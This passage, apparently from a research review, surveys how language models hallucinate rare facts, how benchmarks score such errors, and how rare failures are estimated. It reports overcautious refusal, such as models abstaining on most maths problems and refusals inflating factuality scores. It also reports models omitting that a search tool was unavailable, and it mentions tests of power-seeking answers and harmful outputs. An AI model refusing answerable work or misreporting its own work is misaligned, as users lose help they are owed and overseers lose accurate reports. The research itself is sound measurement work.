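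Increasing the reward for abstaining worsened the trade-off between avoiding wrong answers and keeping right ones. In a test where the model had documents to consult, raising the reward from 0 to 0.5 reduced wrong answers from 19.4% to 15.8%, but right answers fell from 56.6% to 50.5%. The model lost 6.1 right answers per 100 questions to avoid 3.6 wrong ones. This is expected because the higher reward raises the confidence needed to answer from 50% to 75%, so many of the additional answers it withholds are more likely to be right than wrong.

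R-Tuning can make a model refuse questions it could have answered, even on a different kind of task from the one it was trained on. Wei and colleagues took models trained on CRAG and tested them on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The original model solved 83.0% of the problems. After R-Tuning, the model solved only 2.4% and abstained on 91.3%. With the three-level reward, it solved 84.6% and abstained on 2.7%.

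The abstention labels may not have caused all of this damage. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning on CRAG, without "I don't know" labels, also reduced the share of problems solved, to 16.3%. The R-Tuning model may therefore have refused some problems that it could no longer solve. A user who needs one of those problems solved is still much worse off than before the fine-tuning.

### Rewards for stated confidence

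Abstaining hides the difference between an answer that is 40% likely to be right and one that is 1% likely. Damani and colleagues instead train the model to give an answer with a stated confidence, and reward it for both:

reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and q is the stated confidence from 0 to 1. The squared term is the Brier score, which Glenn Brier introduced in 1950 to check forecasts. It is a proper scoring rule, meaning a forecaster gets the best average score by stating the true probability.

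Suppose a model's best guess at someone's birthplace has a 30% chance of being right. If it states 30% confidence, it earns 0.51 when right and loses 0.09 when wrong:

0.3 × 0.51 − 0.7 × 0.09 = 0.09

If it states 90%, it earns 0.99 when right but loses 0.81 when wrong:

0.3 × 0.99 − 0.7 × 0.81 = −0.27

If an answer has probability p of being right and the model states confidence q, the average reward is p² − (q − p)². The penalty (q − p)² is zero only when the stated confidence equals p. The p² term is larger for answers that are more likely to be right, so the reward does not favor a worse answer just because its confidence is easier to judge.

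The reward for correctness is essential. When Damani and colleagues trained a model on the Brier score alone, it learned to give empty or trivial answers with zero confidence, which are perfectly calibrated but useless. Some other proper scoring rules fail even when combined with the reward for correctness. With a logarithmic score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right and is given with 50% confidence gets an average reward of about 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19. A deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence gets 0, so the model would get a higher reward for answering wrongly on purpose.

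In the main experiment, the Qwen2.5-7B base model was trained on 20,000 HotpotQA questions with accompanying paragraphs. Two-thirds of the questions were missing some or all of the relevant paragraphs. The table compares an ordinary reward for correct answers with the combined reward. Calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. The models could not abstain, so every question they did not answer correctly received a wrong answer.

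| Test set and reward | Right | Wrong | Calibration error | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA, ordinary | 63.0% | 37.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 |
| HotpotQA, combined | 62.1% | 37.9% | 0.03 | 0.69 |
| TriviaQA, ordinary | 62.2% | 37.8% | 0.38 | 0.50 |
| TriviaQA, combined | 60.8% | 39.2% | 0.06 | 0.73 |
| SimpleQA, ordinary | 12.4% | 87.6% | 0.88 | 0.50 |
| SimpleQA, combined | 12.1% | 87.9% | 0.34 | 0.60 |

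The combined reward made the stated confidence much more accurate without much change in the error rate. Users or developers could then ignore answers below a chosen confidence. Asking the model to analyse its uncertainty before stating a confidence also helped, but much less. With the ordinary reward, the analysis reduced the calibration error on HotpotQA only from 0.37 to 0.34.

Damani and colleagues also tried a reward of 1 for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and 0.5 for abstaining. They then told the trained model never to abstain and asked for its confidence. Its calibration error on HotpotQA was 0.31, so learning when to abstain had taught it little about stating its confidence accurately. The later method *RL-ARC* (2026) also includes the Brier score in its reward, and uses the confidence a model states both in its reasoning and in its answer.

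### Does this carry over to rare facts?

When a model learned to abstain on CRAG, the behavior clearly carried over to the other three sets of questions. But Wei and colleagues did not break down the results by how rare the facts were, so the effect could be weaker on questions about obscure people than the averages indicate.

SimpleQA is a closer test because many of its questions are about obscure facts. The model with the combined reward got 12% of them right. If it was consistently overconfident, its calibration error of 0.34 means it stated about 46% confidence on average. Its AUROC of 0.60 is a bigger problem for abstention. Under the same bell-curve assumption as before, a confidence cut-off that caught half of its wrong answers would also discard about 36% of its right ones, compared with 19% on TriviaQA.

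The topic of the training questions also mattered. Damani and colleagues trained another version of the model on mathematics. The combined reward reduced the model's calibration error on SimpleQA from 0.84 to 0.54, but its AUROC was 0.52, close to chance. The model had become less confident overall without getting better at distinguishing its right answers from its wrong ones.

A low calibration error can therefore mislead, since a program could get one on SimpleQA by giving every answer 12% confidence. Damani and colleagues also trained a separate classifier to predict whether answers were right. Its calibration error on SimpleQA was only 0.06, but its AUROC was no better than the combined-reward model's, and its calibration error on TriviaQA was 0.37.

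General caution seems to transfer between topics more easily than the ability to recognise a particular gap in knowledge. This could also explain why one of the models that Shi and colleagues trained refused almost every question outside mathematics.

There is less evidence about rare prompts. The GSM8K results show that a model can learn to abstain on factual questions and still attempt mathematics, but school mathematics is common in training data. A model might refuse needlessly when a familiar question takes an unusual form. For example, a model that has learned the capital of France might refuse a question about it written in Morse code because it fails to recognise the name.

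### Teaching rare facts during pretraining

Liu, Lv and colleagues (2026) object in *PretrainRL* that training a model to say "I don't know" hides its lack of knowledge without fixing it. Like Hu and colleagues, they argue that common associations can override the correct one. For example, a model trained on far more text about Brand A's red shoes than about Brand B's blue ones may learn that shoes are red, whatever the brand.

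Their remedy is to make the common false answers less likely while teaching the right ones. They first ask a base model many questions of the same type and list the 20 answers it favours most. For each training question, they pair the right answer with five false ones drawn from this list. They then train the model on the sum of two losses:

loss = DPO loss + λ × next-token loss

Here λ weights the next-token loss, the ordinary pretraining loss. Training on this loss directly raises the right answer's probability, which counters the likelihood displacement that DPO can cause.

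Results on PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, show why both parts are needed. Initially, 13.1% of Qwen3-4B's answers were right. DPO alone reduced this to 9.7%, the next-token loss alone raised it to 30.0%, and the combination raised it to 37.7%. The larger Qwen3-14B improved from 19.4% to 63.4%. DPO alone did help on another set of questions, built from Wikidata, where it raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 20.7% to 33.8%.

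The training questions appear to have come from PopQA itself, so the scores mostly measure how well the models learned the answers they were given. They do not show that the method makes models more accurate about rare facts in general. Despite its name, the method continues the training of finished base models and does not change pretraining from the start.

Liu and colleagues suggest that it can bring out facts a model had already stored. When they asked what Yungay is the capital of, the right answer, Yungay Province, ranked 29th among the model's 50 candidates, with a probability of about 6 × 10⁻³³. They take this as a sign of latent memory, but the answer repeats the name in the question, so a model could produce it without having learned the fact.

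Teaching the facts weakened some other abilities. Qwen3-4B's score fell from 71.8% to 66.1% on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, and from 83.6% to 81.0% on GSM8K, while its MMLU score hardly changed. Ordinary supervised fine-tuning lowered the GSM8K score much further, to 0.5%.

The method needs a list of correct answers, so it cannot help with a birthday the developer doesn't know. Liu and colleagues did not measure abstention, and every training example gives a definite answer. These examples could teach the model to guess about people who aren't on the list, as training examples did in experiments by Kang and colleagues.

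## How are errors on rare facts measured?

Any claim that a method reduces hallucination depends on how researchers count errors. They use several measures, and which of two models scores better can depend on the measure.

### One set of answers, several scores

Suppose two models are each asked 1,000 factual questions. Model A gets 570 right and 370 wrong, and abstains on 60. Model B gets 450 right and 150 wrong, and abstains on 400.

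| Measure | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (right ÷ all questions) | 57% | 45% |
| Error rate (wrong ÷ all questions) | 37% | 15% |
| Precision (right ÷ attempted questions) | 61% | 75% |
| Wrong ÷ questions not answered correctly | 86% | 27% |
| Net score (100 × (right − wrong) ÷ all questions) | 20 | 30 |
| F-score (2 × right ÷ (all + attempted questions)) | 59% | 56% |

Model A has the better accuracy and F-score, and model B does better on everything else.

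*AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025), a test of specialist knowledge from the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, defines "hallucination rate" as wrong answers as a share of the questions a model didn't answer correctly. Model A's 86% therefore means that it gave wrong answers to 86% of those questions, not that 86% of all its answers were false.

This rate can rise when a model improves. Suppose model B learns the answers to 300 of the 400 questions on which it abstained. It still gives 150 wrong answers, but the number of questions it doesn't answer correctly falls from 550 to 250, so its rate rises from 27% to 60%. A very weak model can also get a low rate by declining almost every question. On an earlier version of the AA-Omniscience leaderboard, Artificial Analysis listed the lowest rate, 1%, for MiniCPM5-1B, a model with about a billion parameters.

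The F-score, the main measure for SimpleQA, combines accuracy and precision. One more guess raises it, on average, if the chance of being right is more than half the current score. Model B could therefore expect to raise its F-score with any guess that has a better than 28% chance of being right, but it would need a better than 50% chance to raise its net score.

Models with nearly equal F-scores can also have very different error rates. *SimpleQA Verified* (Haas, Yona and colleagues, 2025), a revision of SimpleQA, reports F-scores of 28.3% for Claude Opus 4 and 28.2% for Gemini 2.5 Flash. But Claude was wrong on 16% of all questions and Gemini on 69%. Claude declined almost two-thirds of them, while Gemini attempted nearly all.

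The net score separates these two models clearly. But when Jackson and colleagues published AA-Omniscience, a model that declined every question would have ranked fourth out of 37. The most cautious of the 36 models they actually tested still attempted 42% of the questions. Jackson and colleagues suggest that a later version could halve the penalty for a wrong answer.

### Sets of short questions

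Mallen and colleagues built PopQA, the question set for their 2023 study of rare facts, from Wikidata entries. They recorded how often people viewed each subject's Wikipedia page, so researchers can compare a model's accuracy on popular and obscure subjects. But page views measure the fame of the subject rather than the fact, so a question about an obscure fact about Einstein would count as popular.

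Newer sets use difficult questions instead of sorting questions by popularity. OpenAI introduced SimpleQA in *Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (2024) because leading models had become too good at older sets such as TriviaQA. SimpleQA has 4,326 short questions on subjects from history to television, and GPT-4o and the Claude models of the time got fewer than half of them right. The paper leaves open whether models that do well on short questions also write accurate long answers.

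Two people supplied a source for each SimpleQA question, and a language model grades the responses. To answer one question, a model must give the day, month and year the Algerian artist Mohammed Racim was born.

Haas and colleagues, at Google, found that the set was less varied than it looked. It included 119 questions about when Colombian municipalities were founded, and almost a third of its questions asked for a date. They removed questions that shared a source, closely resembled each other, or had conflicting sources. They also rebalanced the topics and, when choosing between questions, kept the harder ones.

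They dropped another 809 questions because the publishers of the source pages restrict AI companies' crawlers. A niche fact may appear on only a few websites, so a developer that respects those restrictions might never have trained on it. The finished set has 1,000 questions. Models that can use search and other tools answer nearly all of them correctly, so scores without tools are a poor guide to the accuracy of a chatbot that looks things up.

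AA-Omniscience has 6,000 questions on 42 topics in business, law, health, software engineering, science and the humanities. A program based on GPT-5 wrote them from textbooks, official documentation and similar sources, then revised or removed the ambiguous ones. One question asks for the heating value of coal coke to one decimal place. The correct answer is 24.8, while 25 counts as partially correct and 28.0 as incorrect.

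Models answer without search or other tools. The prompt includes a warning that admitting they don't know is better than giving a wrong answer, so the results show how models behave after a warning most users never give. Partially correct answers count as neither right nor wrong in the net score.

Hard questions aren't always about rare facts. FACTS Parametric, part of *The FACTS Leaderboard* (2025), uses questions on subjects that interest many users and keeps the ones that are hard for models. Wikipedia must support every answer, so models have probably seen the facts in training. A low score may therefore reflect missing knowledge less than the kind of recall failure that Calderon and colleagues found.

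None of these sets records how many times a fact appears in a model's training data. Researchers can use them to measure errors on obscure questions, but not to test directly whether a model's error rate matches the share of facts it saw only once.

### Scoring long answers claim by claim

A biography may contain dozens of claims, so grading the whole text as right or wrong would be too crude. With FActScore, which Min and colleagues introduced in 2023, a language model splits the biography into short claims. Software then finds evidence for each claim, and a language model judges whether the evidence supports it. "She was born in Leeds in 1843 and studied mosses" contains three claims. If only the birthplace is wrong, two-thirds of them are supported.

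Becker and colleagues used this approach for both of the long-answer tests described earlier. They checked the biographies against Wikipedia but used Google Search for WildHalu, because about half of its subjects have no Wikipedia page. The evidence supported 76.6% of their standard fine-tuned Qwen model's claims on WildHalu, more than twice the share on biographies, but these figures are hard to compare because the tests used different subjects and evidence.

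The version of FActScore that Becker and colleagues report averages the share of supported claims across all responses and counts a refusal as 100% supported. A model that refused every request would get a perfect score. Their Recall Rewrite model scored 76.4% on biographies, compared with 34.1% for standard fine-tuning, but it refused half of the requests. Without the refusals, its score is about 52%.

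The same rule exaggerates the effect of preference fine-tuning on OLMo. After DPO, the model's score on biographies rose from 34.7% to 66.3%. This was about twice the rise in its share of supported claims, because the model also refused far more requests. Becker and colleagues warn against interpreting the higher score as evidence that the model wrote better about the same people.

If a score excludes refusals, a model can still raise it by refusing to write about the hardest subjects, or by writing one safe sentence about everyone. Reporting the numbers of refusals, supported claims and unsupported claims is more informative than reporting any percentage alone.

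Claims about obscure subjects are also harder to check. Becker and colleagues excluded claims that the checking model marked as "not known". This avoids penalising true claims for missing evidence, but it could hide invented ones. If a model makes up a school for a little-known botanist, there may be no page that contradicts the claim.

### Questions without an answer

A tester doesn't need a reference answer when asking about something that doesn't exist. UnknownBench's unanswerable questions use invented words for plausible concepts, replace nouns in real questions with invented ones, or rely on a false premise. The benchmark also includes answerable questions, because otherwise a model could get a perfect score by refusing everything.

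On Becker and colleagues' questions with replaced nouns, the Recall Rewrite model refused 79% of the unanswerable ones, compared with 51% for the standard fine-tuned model. But we can work out from the precision figures that it also refused about 47% of the answerable ones, compared with 24% for the standard model. Across both kinds of question, it correctly chose whether to refuse or attempt an answer 65.9% of the time, only slightly more than the standard model's 63.3%.

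Some of the refusals on answerable questions may have been sensible, because a model with 4 billion parameters may not know the answers. UnknownBench still counts every such refusal as a mistake.

In a false-premise test, Claude Mythos Preview rejected the premise 80.0% of the time, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. These figures come from *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online digest of Anthropic's report on Mythos Preview.

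OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a safety report published with the model, describes a related test. A model is given a task that normally requires search, but the search tool is unavailable. OpenAI then counts how often the model's final message fails to mention that the tool was unavailable. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed ten times as often as GPT-6 Astra.

These tests measure whether a model can detect a flawed question, which may be easier than detecting that it lacks an obscure fact. In the Karpathy example, a familiar name was enough to suppress a refusal. A model could therefore do well on invented names and still make up birthdays for minor public figures.

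### Where leading models stood in October 2026

The most recent results covering several developers come from Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, an October 2026 revision of the test. The table combines its published figures with others inferred from the formulas. Percentages are shares of all questions, except in the last column. GPT-6 Astra's result comes from the previous version, so it isn't directly comparable with the others. The test is designed to run without search.

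| Model and setting | Net score | Right | Wrong | Wrong ÷ not answered correctly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon (high) | 54 | about 59% | about 5% | 11% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (max) | 48 | at most 66% | at most 18% | at most 53% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (max) | 46 | 68% | about 22% | about 69% |
| Gemini 4 Argon (high) | at most 46 | at most 48% | 2% to 4% | 4% |
| GPT-6 Astra (high), previous version | 44 | at most 65% | at most 21% | at most 60% |

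Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, but it gave over four times as many wrong answers as Gemini 4 Carbon. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest hallucination rate, partly because it answered at most half of the questions correctly.

Anthropic's models appear on the leaderboard with a "fallback". For Claude Fable 5, the fallback was Claude Opus 4.8, so some answers listed under Claude Fable 5 may have come from Claude Opus 4.8.

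The top score on the original version rose quickly. When Jackson and colleagues published it in November 2025, Claude 4.1 Opus led with 4.8, and the highest accuracy was 39%. The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark* reports that Gemini 3 Pro then reached 13 and only four of 40 models were above zero. In spring 2026, Artificial Analysis ranked Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview first with 33.

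GPT-5.5 had the highest accuracy that spring, at 57%, but its net score was only 20, so it must have answered about 37% of the questions wrongly, much like model A in the invented example. By summer, Claude Fable 5 had reached a net score of 43 with an accuracy of 65%, according to Artificial Analysis.

Most of this improvement seems real, but not all of it came from better recall. Grok 4, one of the two most accurate models at launch, was right on 39% of the questions and wrong on about 39%. On the same version in 2026, Claude Fable 5.1 was right on 67%, 28 points more than Grok 4, and wrong on about 24%, 15 points fewer. Gemini 4 Carbon's result suggests a model can reduce wrong answers much further by abstaining more.

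Reports from developers are harder to compare. OpenAI tested GPT-6 Astra on ChatGPT conversations in which users had flagged factual errors by earlier models. It measured the share of responses with any error and how often a model repeated the error the user had flagged. OpenAI says Astra did substantially better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the first measure and significantly better on the second, with the largest gains at low reasoning settings. It does not say in the section on these results whether the models could search.

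OpenAI warns that these rates are much higher than in ordinary use because it chose error-prone conversations. This choice could also favour a new model. If GPT-5.6 Sol or a closely related model produced some of the flagged errors, the test contains questions chosen because that model got them wrong. Users can flag only the errors they notice, so the test probably underrepresents wrong birthdays for obscure people.

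The share of responses with at least one error also depends on their length. If each claim has a 99% chance of being right and errors are independent, a response with 10 claims contains an error about 10% of the time, and one with 40 claims about 33% of the time.

### How reliable are the scores?

Difficult questions make it easier to tell leading models apart, but scores on them are a poor guide to how often users see errors. Choosing questions that particular models failed can also distort a ranking. Suppose two models each answer 1,000 questions with an 80% chance of getting any one right, and their mistakes fall at random. If a tester keeps only the roughly 200 questions the first model gets wrong, that model scores zero on them, while the second gets about 160 right.

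This may have affected SimpleQA Verified. When choosing among similar questions, Haas and colleagues preferred ones that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet had all got wrong. GPT-4o's F-score was 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on the original SimpleQA, and two newer Claude models scored 4.0 and 4.4 points lower. But the scores of three newer Gemini models changed by less than 1.5 points, so being related to a model used for selection does not explain the whole pattern.

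Selecting hard questions also tends to select faulty ones. If the reference answer is wrong, any model that gives the true answer will be marked wrong. After most of their selection for difficulty, Haas and colleagues removed 145 of the remaining 1,218 questions (12%) because they were ambiguous or their sources conflicted. The share of faulty questions in the original SimpleQA may have been lower, since difficult questions are more likely to have such problems.

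Faulty reference answers matter more as models improve. If Gemini 4 Argon gets 2% to 4% of questions wrong, faulty references for 1% of questions could account for a large part of its apparent error rate. They would account for little of the error rate of a model that gets 40% wrong.

Graders also make mistakes. For example, the original SimpleQA grader marked an answer of 2,111,532 visitors to Edinburgh Castle in 2018 as wrong because the reference figure was 2,111,578. Haas and colleagues accepted a range of values for many numerical questions, which raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's F-score from 56.5% to 58.4% on the same 1,073 questions. They also instructed the grader to count a response that lists several possible answers as not attempted unless it chooses one.

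The grading instructions for AA-Omniscience contain a similar inconsistency. In one example, the reference answer is 100 million and 100.2 million is graded as correct. In another, the reference answer is 28 million and 28.1 million is graded as only partially correct. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash as the grader because it agreed with human graders more often than the other models they tried, but instructions like these could still lead to inconsistent grades. Artificial Analysis (2026) reports that an August update to the grading of several tests, including this one, raised scores slightly.

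The October revision also removed questions that had become too easy, and Artificial Analysis notes that most models score lower on the new version as a result. Claude Fable 5.1's score instead rose from 43 to 46. Removing easy questions is unlikely to explain an increase, so the grading, the other questions or the model's setup may also have changed. With 6,000 questions, a net score near 44 has a margin of error of about 2 points either way, so GPT-6 Astra's one-point lead over Claude Fable 5.1 on the old version could be due to chance.

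The answers can also leak into training data. SimpleQA's questions and answers are public, and each copy on the web makes those facts less rare. Artificial Analysis published only 10% of the original AA-Omniscience questions, choosing ones on which models scored about the same as on the full set. A model trained on the public questions should do better on them than on the private ones. Across 86 models in October 2026, scores averaged only 0.2 points lower on the public questions.

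This is good evidence against widespread training on the published questions, although an average could hide a few exceptions. It is weaker evidence against training on the private questions. Artificial Analysis presumably has to send those to the developer's servers to test a closed model, and if a developer trained on both sets, the comparison would show no difference.

A fact that is rare in one language may be common in another. For example, Racim's date of birth probably appears more often in French and Arabic than in English. AA-Omniscience's questions are all in English, and many of its sources come from English-speaking countries. *Honesty & Hallucinations* reports that, on a multilingual test of factual knowledge, Claude Mythos Preview was wrong on only 12.1% of questions but abstained on 55.2%, which leaves about 33% right.

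Rarity also varies by field. When Jackson and colleagues published their results, Claude 4.1 Opus had the highest net score in law, software engineering and the humanities, GPT-5.1 in business, and Grok 4 in health and science. An overall score can therefore be a poor guide for someone who needs facts from one field. Outsiders can't check these rankings because the 600 public questions are too few to compare models by field.

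## How can failures be measured that are too rare to appear in a normal test?

Question sets such as SimpleQA consist of questions that leading models often get wrong, so they are a poor way to find rare outputs, such as a one-in-10,000 answer that names Sydney as Australia's capital. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* argues more generally that, because people use these models so much, events nobody saw during development are likely to become prominent after release.

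### What a clean test rules out

Suppose a model answers 3,000 questions without an error. If its true error rate is p and the trials are independent, the probability of this result is (1 − p)^3,000. The highest error rate that is still plausible, at 95% confidence, is the one that makes this probability 5%:

(1 − p)^3,000 = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/3,000 = 0.1%

If a test of n trials produces no failures, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is about 3/n, where the 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded. The clean test cannot rule out an error rate of 0.1%, which would cause a million failures in a billion requests. To show that the rate is below one in a million, a tester needs about 3 million trials without a failure.

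The calculation assumes that the questions are a random sample of what users ask and that the grader catches every error. In September 2026, OpenAI cautioned in the alignment section of its GPT-6 Astra report that observing no failures does not establish reliability across settings.

A test can also miss failures on the prompts it includes, because it usually samples only one response to each. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) tested five small open models on 313 harmful requests. When Llama-3.1-8B always chose its most probable token, it gave a harmful response to 1.6% of the requests. When it answered each request 10,000 times with random sampling, it gave at least one harmful response to 74.0%. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%. Answering each request 10,000 times takes more than 3 million responses per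 model, so researchers have looked for methods that need less compute.

### Forecasting from the worst prompts

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each prompt by measuring its elicitation probability, the probability that one sampled response shows the behaviour being tested for. This measure can distinguish between two prompts that both produced a good response in a test, even though one fails once in a million attempts and the other once in fifty.

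Their method has five steps:

1. Collect a sample of prompts, for example 1,000, and measure the elicitation probability p of each.
2. Convert each probability into a score, ψ = −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Take the ten highest scores and note what share of the sample scored at least as high as each one.
4. Fit a straight line, ln(share) = aψ + b, to those ten points.
5. Extend the line to a much smaller share, such as one prompt in 100,000, and convert the score back into a probability.

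The straight line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics for the largest values in a sample. Under fairly general conditions, the highest values follow one of three patterns as the sample grows. Jones and colleagues assume the Gumbel pattern, in which the logarithm of the share falls in a straight line as the score rises.

Suppose the top 1% of prompts have elicitation probabilities of at least 10⁻⁶, and the top 0.1% have at least 10⁻⁴. The size of the exponent shrinks by a third, from 6 to 4. On the straight line, it shrinks by a third again each time the share of prompts falls tenfold.

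| Share of prompts | Exponent | Elicitation probability | ψ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 1% (measured) | 6 | 0.0001% | −2.63 |
| Top 0.1% (measured) | 4 | 0.01% | −2.22 |
| Top 0.01% (forecast) | 2.67 | 0.22% | −1.81 |
| Top 0.001% (forecast) | 1.78 | 1.7% | −1.41 |

A developer who expects 100,000 such prompts would therefore forecast that the model fails on the worst one about 1.7% of the time, even if no failure occurred in the test.

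The forecast is sensitive to small differences in the measurements. If the top 0.1% had reached only 10⁻⁴·⁵, about a third of the value in the table, the forecast for the top 0.001% would fall to 0.3%, about a sixth of the original. Fitting the line to ten points reduces this sensitivity, but the whole forecast still depends on ten prompts.

The same line gives the share of prompts above any chosen threshold. Together with the measured probabilities, it also gives the chance of at least one failure in use:

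1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

The chance of at least one failure can be high even if every prompt is fairly safe. If 100,000 prompts are each run once, and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing, the chance of at least one failure is 63%.

### How accurate the forecasts were

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for dangerous information and on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would take misaligned actions, such as seeking power. Factual errors were not among the main tests.

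The method used 100 to 1,000 requests for dangerous information to forecast the worst elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 such requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and it was too low 34% of the time. A log-normal baseline, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ten, was too low 72% of the time. Underestimating more often is worse for safety because a low forecast can make a developer overconfident.

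Some forecasts were far off. The average error was 1.7 powers of ten, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If the 72% figure covers the same forecasts, the other 28% must have missed by an average of at least 3.5 powers of ten.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single run of the model. In a smaller test, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 responses to each prompt from Claude 3.5 Haiku and searched them for a keyword. The average error fell to 0.17 powers of ten. The error may be smaller partly because the probabilities covered a narrower range, since a hundred responses cannot measure probabilities far below 1%.

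For hallucination, the elicitation probability of a factual question is the probability that the model answers it falsely. For short answers, this is 1 minus the combined probability of answering correctly and abstaining. It may be 95% for a question about an obscure person's birthday, so no forecast is needed. The method would be more useful for questions that a model nearly always gets right, such as capitals or the maximum dose of a common drug. A developer could measure 1,000 such questions and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 100,000.

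The line fails if the rarest prompts differ in kind from the tested ones. Suppose one question in 100,000 names a drug that the model confuses with another. A sample of 1,000 questions has a 99% chance of including no such question, and the ten highest scores among the other questions can't be used to predict the confusion. This is a serious weakness of the method because [rare types of prompt are also the ones most likely to be absent from fine-tuning data].

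Jones and colleagues also note that their forecasts covered at most three orders of magnitude and assumed that users would send the same kinds of prompts as the testers. Extrapolating from 1,000 test prompts to a billion requests would span six. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) changes the model instead of the forecasting method, training agents so that a small set of tasks better predicts their worst risk scores on a larger set.

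### Sampling from a model that fails more often

Forecasting requires an elicitation probability for each prompt, which is expensive to measure when failures are rare. Angell and colleagues reduce the cost with importance sampling. They sample responses from an altered model that fails more often, then correct for the alteration:

estimated probability = average of h(x) × p(x)/q(x)

- **h(x)** is 1 if response x is a failure and 0 otherwise.
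- **p(x)** is the probability that the original model gives response x.
- **q(x)** is the probability that the altered model gives it.

Suppose the original model answers "Sydney" once in 10,000 attempts and the altered model does so 20% of the time. Each "Sydney" from the altered model counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005 of a failure. We would expect about 100 "Sydney" answers in 500 responses from the altered model, which gives the correct rate of 100 × 0.0005/500, or one in 10,000. If we took 500 responses from the original model instead, we would have a 95% chance of seeing no failures.

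Angell and colleagues alter the model by adding a direction to its internal state, as Ferrando and colleagues did with the "unknown name" signal. Stronger steering produces more failures but also makes the responses less like the original model's, which makes the correction noisier. Angell and colleagues therefore mix the steered model's probabilities with the original's, or switch back to the original model partway through a response, and choose the settings that should give the least noise.

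On harmful requests, this method needed only 500 to 1,000 samples to match estimates from 10,000 ordinary samples. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) has the same goal. According to Angell and colleagues, it uses a random walk that favours responses with the property of interest, and its experiments measured the readability of stories written by a small model.

Angell and colleagues also tested hallucination, using 20 leading questions and two models of 7 and 8 billion parameters. Another language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for hallucination and for coherence, and a response counted as a hallucination if both scores were at least 50. Importance sampling was at least as accurate as ordinary sampling at every sample size, but it helped less than in their sycophancy tests because the hallucinations were more common. The method can therefore work for hallucination,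 but a test of 20 questions chosen to mislead a model doesn't measure how often the model hallucinates in ordinary use.

The method also requires access to the model's weights, so outsiders can't apply it to most commercial models. And the altered model may make different mistakes from the original. If steering makes the model invent people but the original's rare error is to confuse two drugs, the estimate could be far too low unless the sample is very large.

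### Estimating failures across many prompts

Angell and colleagues hold the prompt fixed and vary the response. In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) vary the prompt instead. They estimate how often a randomly drawn prompt makes a model output a particular token, given that the model always chooses the most probable next token.

The researchers used three very small transformers, with one, two and four layers, and eight kinds of random input, such as strings of English words or pieces of Python code. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model on about 4.3 billion inputs of each kind. They then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs. Ordinary sampling would usually not produce a given one of these tokens in so few runs.

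Two of their methods use importance sampling on the inputs. Both oversample input tokens that raise the target token's score, then correct for the oversampling. One method adjusts each position in the input separately. The other changes one token at a time in a random walk, so it can find tokens that raise the score only in combination. The first did better on the smaller models and the second on the larger ones.

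Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which does not need to find an input that causes the failure. The more successful version works as follows:

1. Run the model on n ordinary inputs and record its internal state just before it chooses a token.
2. Split each state into two parts, one along a direction that leads to the target token and one containing everything else.
3. Combine every first part with every second part, which gives n² artificial states.
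4. Count the share of these states that would produce the target token.

With 65,536 inputs, this gives about 4.3 billion artificial states with little extra computation. The estimate is correct only if the two parts vary independently, which they may not.

Importance sampling was the more accurate approach overall, and both beat ordinary sampling. But Wu and Hilton argue that searching for inputs cannot always work. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a function that scrambles any text into a fixed-length code. Nobody can feasibly find a text that produces a chosen code, but we can easily estimate the probability of each code by treating the output as random.

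The ranking also depends on how the estimates are scored. Wu and Hilton used a score that gives a penalty of 6.7 for a tenfold underestimate but only 1.4 for a tenfold overestimate. An estimate of zero would get an infinite penalty, so they first rescaled the estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities. A tester would not have those probabilities in practice.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, replaced this with a score that stays finite when the estimate is zero. They found that input search often returns zero for the rarest tokens, while activation extrapolation tends to overestimate. Their own method moves in stages through the model's internal states towards the failure. It did better than activation extrapolation on two of the three models when the score penalized overestimates and underestimates about equally.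 When the score penalized underestimates much more heavily, activation extrapolation could score better because its estimates were too high. A developer worried about a dangerous medical error might reasonably prefer the method that overestimates.

For hallucination, the target could be the token "Sydney" and the inputs questions about Australia's capital. But Wu and Hilton drew each input token independently, which produces strings no user would write. Also, few false statements consist of a single token. Wu and Hilton suggest generating inputs with another model and having a language model decide whether a failure occurred, for example by checking code for bugs. A fact-checking model could do this for biographies, but its mistakes would affect the estimate.

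In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare failures without access to a model's weights. They draw random prompts, keep those that get the worst responses, and generate variations of them that get responses at least as bad. They repeat this with a stricter cut-off each time. If three rounds each keep the worst 10% of prompts, and 30% of the final group produce failures, the estimated probability of failure is 0.1³ × 0.3, or 0.03%.

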